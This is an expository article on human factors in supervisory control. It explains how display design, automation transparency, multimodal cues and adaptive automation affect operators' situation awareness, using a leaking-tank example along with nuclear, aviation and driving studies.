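Suppose the leaking tank's original display consists of four numbers. At the tenth hour, the level is normal, the valve is 60 per cent open, 60 litres a minute are flowing in, and 50 are reaching the process. An operator can detect the leak from these numbers, but only if they remember that the valve is usually 50 per cent open and think to subtract one flow from the other.

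A designer could first draw the valve position as a bar, with a shaded band from 47 to 53 per cent to mark its normal range. The valve leaves the band after the third hour, and an operator who has just come on duty can see this without knowing any earlier reading. This supports perception, which is level 1 of situation awareness. However, a fixed band is correct only while the process draws its usual 50 litres a minute. If the process needs 60, the valve will be outside the band although nothing is wrong, and operators may learn to ignore the band. The band should therefore move as the draw changes.

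The next addition is a graph of the valve's position over time. The time scale matters because the valve moves only a sixth of a percentage point in ten minutes, so a ten-minute graph looks flat. A 24-hour graph shows 14 flat hours followed by a steady climb of ten points. The operator can then see that the valve is moving and when it started. This also supports level 1 and provides the information needed for projection.

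To show the imbalance, the designer can draw the inflow and the flow to the process as two horizontal bars, one above the other on the same scale, and join their right-hand ends with a line. When the flows match, the line is vertical. At the tenth hour the upper bar is longer and the line slants. In a sound tank, a slanting line would mean that the tank was filling. Here the level is steady, so the water must be going somewhere else. The display can also do the last step of the calculation:

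unaccounted flow = inflow − flow to the process − rate at which stored water increases

This display supports level 2 situation awareness, understanding, because it shows the operator a loss of water and not just an unusual valve position. The accuracy of the meters limits how early it can reveal a leak. If each meter can be wrong by two litres a minute, the unaccounted flow can be wrong by four, so the leak stands out only after the fourth hour.

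The operator still has to separate a leak from other causes, and the combination of readings makes this possible. Flows are in litres a minute:

| Situation | Valve | Inflow reading | Process reading | Unaccounted flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The process draws more | 60% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Supply pressure has fallen | 60% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Leak | 60% | 60 | 50 | 10 |
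| Inflow meter reads too high | 50% | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Process meter reads too low | 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Each cause gives a different pattern, but if the process meter stuck at 50 while the process began to draw 60, all the readings would be the same as for a leak. To tell the two faults apart, the operator would need a second meter or someone to go and look at the tank.

For level 3, projection, the designer can extend the valve's trend as a dashed line until it reaches 100 per cent, 40 hours ahead. This projection holds only if the leak keeps growing at the same rate. If that rate doubled, only 20 hours would be left, so a range shows the uncertainty better than a single time. Adding a prediction does not guarantee better awareness. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (2017) compared a conventional display and a virtual reality display for supervising robots, each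 with and without predictions, and tested operators with SAGAT. With predictions, average scores were slightly higher in virtual reality and slightly lower on the conventional display, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Overviews and goals

A clearer display helps only when the operator is looking at it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) noted in *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000) that a nuclear plant's computer displays may have hundreds or even thousands of pages. An overview shows a few indicators of every major system's condition together on one screen, so the operator knows which page to open.

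Allsop and colleagues describe an early display that mapped 100 sensor values from a nuclear plant onto a single octagon. The octagon was regular when the plant was normal, and a growing distortion meant something was going wrong. People notice a lopsided shape much more easily than one abnormal reading among a hundred.

Combining readings can also hide a fault. If one corner of an octagon showed the simple average of 12 readings, a 24 per cent change in one of them would move that corner by only 2 per cent. If one reading rose while another fell, the corner might not move at all. An overview therefore works better if it shows the largest departure from normal in each group, or a meaningful quantity such as the tank's unaccounted flow, instead of an average.

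Designers must also decide which readings to group together. Conventional screens often group them by equipment, with pumps on one page and valves on another, but the operator wants to know whether the process will keep getting enough water. A display organised around that goal would show, for example, that the inlet can supply 100 litres a minute, the process is taking 50, a leak is taking 10, and 40 are left in reserve. Seeing the reserve shrink helps the operator understand the system's current state and project its future state.

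*The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* (2025) describes an experimental interface organised this way. One quarter of its main screen shows whether the radiation safety goals are being met. Another compares the supply of cooling water with the demand and shows the difference.

### Ecological interface design

The tank's balance display works because water is conserved. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen generalized this idea in ecological interface design, a method they set out in 1992. They proposed that a display should show both the readings from a process and its physical constraints, meaning the relations that must hold if the process is working properly.

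The method has two parts, which *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* (2024) summarises as deciding what information to show and how to present it. To decide what to show, the designer describes the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For the tank, they might look like this:

| Level of description | The tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the process supplied with water |
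| Physical laws | Water in equals water out plus any increase in storage |
| Functions | Supply, storage, delivery |
| Equipment | Inlet valve, tank, pump, pipes |
| Physical form | Where each pipe runs and what condition it is in |

An operator can diagnose a fault by moving down the levels. For example, when the supply is shrinking, the operator can check the water balance, find that water is missing between the inlet and the process, and then look for the damaged pipe or tank wall.

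Designers use Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of controlling behaviour to decide how to show the information. People act by skill when they respond smoothly to what they see, by rule when they recognise a familiar sign and know what to do, and by knowledge when they have to reason from how the system works. An ecological display should let operators use the first two, which are easier, when these are enough, and support reasoning when they are not. The slanting line does both, since an experienced operator can treat it as a familiar sign and a puzzled one can use it to work out where the water went.

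The main argument for the method is that it can help operators notice faults that nobody foresaw. Designers write procedures and set alarms for the events they expect. An unexpected fault must still obey the laws of physics, so it will disturb some balance, and an operator who can see that balance may notice the fault. This holds only for balances that the designer included and the plant can measure.

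*Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness* warns that an ecological cockpit display may become too complex to use without some automated advice. It suggests pairing the display with simple instructions, which would keep workload low in standard situations. The display would let pilots judge whether the automation's advice was sound and find an alternative if it failed.

*Integrated System Design* (2016) lists controlled experiments with favourable results in process control, aviation, neonatal intensive care, computer network management and military command. However, many of the process control experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. In *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, Lau and Jamieson acknowledged that evidence from industrial settings was scarce, and they designed their displays for an experiment that would provide some.

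### A test with nuclear crews

That experiment took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports how well the operators performed. Six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copied took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. Only the turbine operators' results counted, because the ecological displays covered only the turbine side.

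The experiment compared three kinds of display. The traditional screens reproduced the plant's old wall panels as diagrams with numbers. The advanced screens kept the diagrams and added small trend graphs and some combined shapes. The ecological screens showed balances of mass and energy, such as a comparison of the heat that steam lost in the condenser with the heat that seawater gained. Alarms looked the same in all three.

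Each crew worked through six scenarios, one for each combination of display and scenario type. Plant procedures could resolve the faults in only three of them. Each scenario began with five to ten minutes of monitoring. The first alarm came within the next minute, and the crew had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the fault. An expert watched and gave points for actions that specialists had listed beforehand as the best response.

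The ecological displays had a marked advantage only when operators were monitoring before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. They made little difference when a procedure applied or after the alarm had sounded. Averaged over all four situations, the three displays did not differ detectably.

Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue after the alarm. To explain why it did not, they suggested that crews then spent more time carrying out planned actions, which requires less reasoning, and noted that all three displays used the same controls. The alarm may also have removed any head start the ecological displays had given, because it alerted every crew to the problem. The leaking tank would probably show the same pattern. The balance display is most useful in the first fifty hours, before the low-level alarm alerts everyone to the leak.

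The result is promising but tentative. Each average came from only six operators, and the expert who scored them could presumably see which display they were using. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found each scenario. Operators found the work easier with both newer displays than with the traditional one, so the adjustment may have removed part of a display's real effect. The adjusted scores compare the displays at equal workload rather than measuring how well the operators actually did. The monitoring period lasted ten minutes, so the results don't show how the displays would affect operators during a quiet eight-hour shift.

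In 2007 Catherine Burns and colleagues reported that operators in the same experiment had better situation awareness with the ecological displays in scenarios beyond the plant's design basis, the set of events its designers had planned for. The benefit did not appear in scenarios within the design basis, where operators could rely on procedures. This may be because procedures already specify which readings to check and how to interpret them. Burns and colleagues recommended supplementing ecological displays with displays designed around specific tasks.

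Kwok (2007) reached a more cautious conclusion in a thesis from the same project, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*. Measured by the operators' own ratings and two sets of questions about the plant, awareness was comparable with ecological and traditional displays. The two accounts can both be right. If a display raised awareness by half a standard deviation in half the scenarios and had no effect in the rest, the average gain would be a quarter of a standard deviation, far too small to detect reliably with six operators. The operators had also had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, compared with years of using traditional displays. Matching the familiar format after so little practice is a respectable result, but it does not show that the ecological displays would lead to higher awareness with more practice, as Kwok expected.

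### Showing what the automation is doing

An ecological display shows the state of the process, but operators of automated systems also need to know what the automation is doing to it. Automation transparency is the extent to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. For the tank, a transparent display might show that the controller is holding the level steady, that it has opened the valve by ten points in ten hours to do so, and that the valve will be fully open in 40 hours.

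The word can cause confusion because engineers in some fields use it to mean the opposite. They call a computer network "transparent" when users do not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call these two meanings "seeing into" and "seeing through" the automation. They give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can go wrong with "seeing through". MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, contributed to two fatal crashes. Its developers had deliberately designed it to work without the pilots noticing.

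*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most relevant experiments for control rooms, three studies with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. This automation included controllers like the tank's, interlocks that block an action until certain conditions are met, and protections that shut equipment down to prevent damage. Crews performed better when they could see what it was doing.

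The benefit did not recur in the third study, in which automation carried out the steps of a procedure and separate displays showed what it was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency can make up for the hidden influence of component automation, but warned designers not to assume the same for automation that acts more like another member of the crew.

The difference has several possible explanations. Component automation can conceal a fault by compensating for it, so displaying its actions gives operators information they would otherwise lack. Crews already know the procedures and may be able to follow an automated one from its effects on the plant. The separate displays may also have drawn attention away from the process. The third study changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed, so its results cannot show which change mattered. Designers should at least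 put information about a controller beside the valve it moves, where operators will see it while checking the process.

### Does transparency add to workload?

A display with more information takes longer to read, but it can help the operator work out what is happening sooner. Suppose a panel explaining the controller's actions takes five seconds to read and the operator checks it every ten minutes, for a total of 30 seconds an hour. If the panel saves a minute on each diagnosis, it saves time overall only when the operator has to diagnose faults more than once every two hours. Faults are less frequent than that in most plants. The panel may still be worthwhile, because the operator reads it when there is time to spare and saves the minute during a fault, when time is short.

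In 2022 Koen van de Merwe and colleagues systematically reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. The results varied with the task, the kind of automation and how well the designers had fitted the extra information into the main display.

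Skraaning and colleagues were less impressed by the experiments they examined in 2020, which tested an influential model from US military research. The model divides transparency into three levels that parallel Endsley's: what an automated agent is doing, its reasons and its predictions. Effects on workload were mostly weak and not statistically significant, although one experiment found large effects on only some aspects of workload. Evidence about situation awareness was no stronger. One experiment found small gains, another found none, and several did not report it. Designers had also interpreted the model differently across experiments, so the same "level" of transparency could mean different information on the screen.

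Both reviews suggest that adding a modest amount of well-placed information does not generally increase workload by much. However, few of these experiments tested operators who were already overloaded, for whom even five seconds of reading might matter.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose how transparent it was worked no better than a fixed setting. Choosing also gives operators one more thing to do.

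### What the standards ask for

The most detailed guidance on monitoring displays is the NRC's NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. Its fourth revision (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) has 15 sections on subjects including individual displays, alarms, automation, workstations and large overview panels. A new section deals with how these resources work together to support a crew.

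NRC staff use the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* to review plant designs. The third revision, published in 2020, states that a review criterion "is not a requirement" and that reviewers may accept a design that departs from it. One criterion is a standard screen layout, with data, controls and messages in the same place on every page. Others cover trend graphs, plant diagrams, displays that combine several values in one shape, and displays of critical safety functions, which group information by goal. Under the guidelines, designers should also analyse what information operators need before deciding how to present it.

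ISO 11064, the international standard for control centres, similarly recommends using size, shape and grouping to make critical, changing and high-priority information stand out on overview displays, and keeping text and decoration to a minimum. Like NUREG-0700, it recommends consistency between displays. It also notes that several people can look at a large overview together.

The evidence behind a particular guideline can be hard to trace. According to the NRC, its staff establish what reviewers need, develop the guidance from existing standards, experiments and operating experience, and have it peer reviewed before publication. Each guideline in NUREG-0700 carries a code for its source. The guideline on standard screen layout cites a 1994 NRC guideline document and, apparently, an earlier edition of NUREG-0700, so a reader who follows the codes finds more guidance before reaching any experiment.

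In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that much of the NRC's human factors guidance rests on research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and on qualitative experience from plants. Only a limited amount comes from nuclear experiments.

The evidence for advice on display design varies in strength. Rules about character size and contrast can draw on a long record of laboratory measurements of vision. Experiments also support advice on combining values in one shape and on showing physical constraints. The NRC reviewed many of these experiments in *Advanced Information Systems Design*, but found too little research on several questions to support guidance. It also warned that displays that appeal to engineers may not suit operators, and that a badly chosen format can make performance worse. Advice on what belongs on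 an overview screen, or how to arrange hundreds of display pages, depends more on expert judgement and experience.

The 2020 edition of NUREG-0700 acknowledges some of these gaps. Where the evidence could not support detailed criteria, an appendix describes the process designers should follow, and reviewers judge each case separately. A reviewer could use the guidelines to check that the bars on the redesigned tank display are legible and appear in the same place on every page. To find out whether operators would recognise the leak sooner, the plant would have to test them in a simulator with a fault they did not expect.

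## Cues and automation that respond to the operator's attention

The bars on the redesigned tank display help only an operator who is looking at them. Designers can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere through peripheral vision, sound or touch. Some systems also use sensors to estimate the operator's state and respond by changing the display or taking over part of the work.

### Lights at the edge of vision and vibrations on the wrist

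Pilots often miss mode changes, partly because they must look directly at the annunciator to read it. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two studies of cues that pilots can notice without looking directly at them. In both, instructor pilots flying a desktop simulator of a modern airliner had to detect mode changes they had not commanded and other events, such as nearby traffic.

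Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested two visual cues, a more conspicuous annunciator and a strip along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more mode changes with either cue than with the standard annunciator. In 1999 Sklar and Sarter tested a device that vibrated on the pilot's wrist. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the 21 pilots in that study were split into three equal groups. Pilots with only the standard display noticed 83 per cent of the changes. Those who felt a vibration, with or without the display, noticed nearly all of them, usually about a second sooner. Neither kind of cue made pilots worse at flying or detecting traffic.

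Vibration's advantage over visual cues was clearest when pilots were busiest. Pilots cued by vibration still detected almost every change, while those given visual cues missed a considerable number. A follow-up study found that people notice such visual cues less well against moving objects of a similar colour, which are common on modern flight decks. However, pilots sometimes missed the vibration when they were using the arm that received it to work the controls.

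The cues also indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, either by colour or by vibration on the inner or outer wrist. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168 with vibration.

These pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task, which probably explains why they did fairly well even with the standard display. The 747 pilots who flew a more realistic trip failed to look at about a third of new modes within 20 seconds. The benefit of vibration could therefore be larger on real flights, because there is more room for improvement, or smaller, because pilots would not be expecting it.

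Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) pooled 45 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* and found that adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved performance. Vibration could also replace a visual alert, but it did not effectively replace visual cues that showed a direction. This is a reason for caution about relying only on a directional vest like the one Wang and colleagues tested.

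*When to use vibrotactile displays* (2022), a set of five meta-analyses, likewise found that touch was better than vision for alerts, and when people had another visual task to do. It found little difference between touch and sound, though individual studies have favoured one or the other. In *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train*, adding sound to a visual warning helped people resume control faster, but adding vibration did not. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched several screens for targets, and those given both sound and vibration did substantially better than those with no cue. The best choice probably depends on which sense the job leaves free. A vibration may work better than another sound in a noisy control room, but worse in a vehicle that already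 shakes.

### What a cue costs

Every cue interrupts what the operator is doing. Sarter cites a 1999 experiment in which McFarlane compared several ways of timing interruptions. People who had to respond immediately dealt with the interruption promptly but made more errors in the task they had left. People who could choose when to respond were more accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late.

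An interruption is less disruptive if the operator can judge its importance without stopping work. One alarm design from the 1980s signals whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, it is better than a simple on/off alarm at helping operators decide when to switch tasks.

Operators may habituate to a cue that keeps recurring without requiring action, meaning that they stop responding to it, like hospital staff with alarm fatigue. A single simulator session is a poor test of this. The six crews in the Boeing 737 study had 521 mode changes in total, or about 87 per flight. If each one set off a vibration, pilots might soon stop attending to it. A designer could limit the cue to changes that the pilot did not command, but pilots might then rely on it and check the annunciator even less.

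Cues can also draw attention away from what they don't mark. People find a change on a screen faster when a vibration on their back matches its position, and more slowly when the vibration points to the wrong place. In 1999 Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had soldiers search a simulated landscape for military targets, some of which the display marked. The marks helped them find those targets but made them more likely to miss an unmarked target that was more important. For the leaking tank, a cue on the valve indicator would help with this leak but might make the operator slower to notice a fault in the pump.

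### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system responds to the operator as well as to the process, whereas an ordinary cue responds only to the process. The system repeatedly senses the operator, estimates the operator's state, decides whether to act, and, if so, changes the display or the division of work. In the tank's control room, an eye tracker might record that the operator has not looked at the valve for half an hour. Software estimates that the operator is probably unaware of the drift. Based on this estimate and how far the valve has moved, it puts the valve's trend on the main screen. The tracker then records whether the operator looks at the trend.

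Researchers have tried such loops with air traffic controllers. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain activity to estimate workload. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that adjusts the level of automation to the controller's vigilance, which it estimates from brain activity and eye movements. The two systems need opposite rules because an overloaded controller needs more help, while one who is out of the loop may need more to do.

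Estimates also lag behind changes in the operator's state. In *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that researchers typically analyse EEG in 30-second windows, although some use windows as short as three seconds. Their review of two decades of research found limited work on displays that adapt to the user's mental state in safety-critical jobs.

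### Estimating situation awareness from the body

Most of these systems estimate workload, fatigue or vigilance. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to estimate situation awareness. (This is Tristan Endsley, not the Endsley who developed the three-level theory.) Thirty-one people aged 20 to 38 did a 24-minute flight task in which they monitored dials, lights and an autopilot, answered radio calls and managed fuel. They wore six kinds of sensor, which recorded EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements and pupil size, heartbeat, breathing, and skin conductance.

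The simulation froze 12 times, once every 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions and averaged them over three consecutive freezes, which left 300 observations. They then fitted equations that predicted these scores from the sensor readings.

They measured accuracy with a statistic called Q², which compares the model's errors on data it has not seen with the errors from always guessing the average score:

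Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. The table shows results for a single equation that could draw on all the sensors, a weighted combination of six separate predictions, and a combination of only EEG and eye tracking.

| Level of awareness | Single equation | Six predictions combined | EEG and eye tracking |
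|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 2. Understanding | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 3. Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores among the readings, none of 50 sets of models did as well. The sensors therefore carried some information about the scores, but not much. At a Q² of 0.36, the typical error is 80 per cent of the error from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.36) = 0.8). The figure of 0.48 is probably optimistic, because Smith and colleagues chose the two sensors after seeing which worked best in the same data. They acknowledged that the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real operations.

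The study does not show that the method works for new people. Smith and colleagues tested the models by holding back a fifth of the observations at a time, but every participant appeared in every fifth. Each model was therefore trained on about eight of the ten scores from each person, and could predict the other two partly from who the person was. For example, if someone with unusually large pupils had scored highly eight times, the model could predict two more high scores without detecting any change in awareness. Shuffling would not expose this if it also broke the link between people and their scores. Averaging over three freezes adds to the problem because neighbouring scores share some of the same answers.

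Studies of related states have tested models on people whose data were not used in training, with uneven results. In *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025), an EEG model's accuracy averaged 51 per cent across 19 new people, with individual results from zero to almost 100 per cent. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) tested models on each of 72 people in turn. Models based on facial and head movements recorded by camera were 43 per cent accurate, compared with 51 per cent for those based on task performance. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports more encouraging results from wearable sensors, with estimates of stress and effort above chance for most of 21 new people.

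A control room with a stable crew could avoid the problem by training a model for each operator. Each operator would first have to complete many simulator freezes, and the model might not work as well on a night shift or during a kind of fault absent from the training.

### Adaptive automation compared with fixed automation

Some experiments have switched work between the operator and the automation on a schedule, without sensing the operator. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) reviews several of them. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people monitored automation better after temporarily doing the task by hand than if the automation had run throughout. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. With shorter cycles, people performed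 better on the switched task but had a higher workload, and the researchers warned that very short cycles could disrupt people's other tasks.

In a 2014 driving simulator study, Merat and colleagues compared automation that handed back control at fixed intervals with automation that did so when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the scheduled handovers because they could prepare for them, whereas the gaze trigger returned control when they were not looking at the road. A system can therefore estimate attention correctly and still respond unhelpfully.

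Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures, such as awareness and recovery from failures, by 0.30. It reduced workload by 0.50. The benefits were largest for systems that responded to the operator's state, and smallest and least consistent for those that responded to poor performance.

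These estimates are rough. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the estimate, which is surprising because different sets of studies measured each outcome. Johnson also combined systems that adapt by themselves with systems that let the user choose. More importantly, a comparison with manual control cannot show that adapting helps, because fixed automation might have reduced workload just as much. The evidence that adaptive automation can help people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better than a good fixed design. None of the studies measured whether people kept their manual skills over the long term.

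### How adaptation fails

Like alarms for rare hazards, detections of a rare mental state will often be false. If an operator is overloaded for 5 per cent of the time, and a detector recognises 80 per cent of overloaded minutes but also flags 10 per cent of the others, it will flag 135 minutes in every 1,000. Only 40 of these will be correct, so about seven in ten of the resulting changes to the operator's work will be unnecessary. Low brain activation may also mean either too little work or too much, as in the Tetris experiment, so a system that gave more work to everyone with low activation could make an overload worse. Ratings are not a secure basis for such changes either, because Griffiths and colleagues obtained conflicting results with them.

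Even a correct estimate can lead to a change that surprises the operator. Adaptive automation adds mode changes that the operator did not command, the kind that pilots already miss. An operator who doesn't notice that the automation has handed back a task may leave it undone. Johnson found that people trusted adaptive systems more appropriately when the display showed who was in control and why that had changed. Johnson also cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation that stepped in after poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, compared with automation that responded to events or that people controlled.

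An aid can also switch off while the operator still needs it. If an aid switches on during an alarm flood because the operator's workload is high, it lowers the workload, which causes the system to switch it off, and the workload rises again. A chattering alarm switches on and off in a similar way, and the same remedy applies. The system can keep the aid on until workload is well below the level that triggered it, or until the plant is stable.

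Smith and colleagues suggest that automation could gradually return tasks to an operator whose awareness is slipping, to bring the operator back into the loop. If awareness became critically low, however, the system might have to take tasks over instead, because the operator would be likely to make mistakes. Such a system would need to distinguish moderately low from very low awareness, which is hardly possible with current estimates.

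### Cameras that watch the driver

Driver monitoring is the most widespread technology that adapts to an operator's attention. Cabrall and colleagues examined partially automated cars from seven manufacturers in about 2017. Most of the cars used the steering wheel to estimate attention, and only Cadillac used a driver-facing camera. A steering sensor detects touch or force, so a driver can satisfy it with one hand while reading a phone. Cameras have since become much more common, and the European Union now requires new cars to warn distracted drivers.

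A camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, for how long, and whether the eyelids are closing, so it can detect a long look at a phone or signs of drowsiness. It cannot show whether the driver has understood what is on the road, just as the eye trackers in the 747 simulator could not show whether pilots had understood a mode label. Where a driver should look also depends on the traffic. A glance at the mirror takes the eyes off the road ahead, but a driver about to change lanes needs it. Cabrall and colleagues therefore recommend that monitoring systems take the situation into account.

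Warnings change where drivers look. The best evidence comes from test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Gaze monitoring would have classed these drivers as attentive, but they apparently expected the automation to deal with the object.

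Drivers also learn to respond to a warning system's reminders without necessarily watching the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They usually responded to a reminder within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Over time, they let fewer reminders escalate to stronger warnings, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things.

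The timing of warnings also limits how much protection they give. In the Tesla system that Cabrall and colleagues described, the screen began to pulse two seconds after the first message, beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds, and the car started to slow down at 30 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 900 metres in that time.

### Keeping operators engaged

A warning acts after attention has already lapsed. Cabrall and colleagues looked for ways to prevent this in 34 publications on supervising automation, only two of which concerned cars. Three raters sorted each publication's recommendations into six groups, giving one point for the best match and half a point for the second best:

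| Approach | Points |
|---|---|
| Support the operator's understanding, for example with better displays | 34.0 |
| Automate for less of the time, or over a narrower range of conditions | 33.5 |
| Make use of the surrounding task and environment | 32.0 |
| Train, select or reward operators | 23.5 |
| Share control, or change how responsible the operator feels | 5.5 |
| Do not ask people to monitor automation | 3.0 |

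The points measure how often researchers recommended an approach, not how well it works, and the raters agreed only moderately better than chance. Avoiding the job altogether may have scored low because the search was for ways to keep people attentive in it. After studying videos of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, Banks and colleagues argued in 2018 that a person should either drive or have no responsibility for driving.

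When monitoring is unavoidable, vigilance research most directly supports giving operators breaks. But somebody has to watch during the break, and a driver who is alone has to stop the car. Rotating operators between jobs gives them a change while keeping them working, but it requires more handovers. If it takes five minutes to understand the state of a plant, an operator who moves every half-hour spends about 17 per cent of the time catching up, compared with about 4 per cent for one who moves every two hours.

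Added tasks can relieve monotony, but they may take the operator's eyes off the process. Games and rewards have the same risk. In a 2016 driving simulation, Lutteken and colleagues gave drivers points that they could earn and spend when deciding on lane changes. This encouraged cooperative driving, but it does not show that the drivers would have noticed a failure of the automation sooner. A useful added task should make the operator look at something that matters and work out what it means. For example, calculating the difference between the tank's two flows every hour would reveal the leak, whereas an operator could log the readings without working out what they mean.

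Shared control keeps the operator acting continuously instead of adding a separate task. In a 2012 driving simulator study, Mulder and colleagues had the steering wheel apply a gentle force towards the automation's target path, while the driver still had to steer. Drivers steered more steadily and had better safety scores. In a 2016 simulator study, Janssen used automation to back up the driver. Drivers kept their position in the lane better, and accepted the system more readily, than when control passed back and forth between them and the car. These results are promising for driving, but neither experiment tested whether drivers stay engaged over months of use.

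Continuous shared control is less suitable for a plant with hundreds of automatic loops, because one person cannot control them all. Operators could instead run a few important loops by hand for a short time each shift, as in the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. An operator who took over the leaking tank's valve at the tenth hour would have to keep it 60 per cent open to hold the level steady, and would have good reason to look for the cause.
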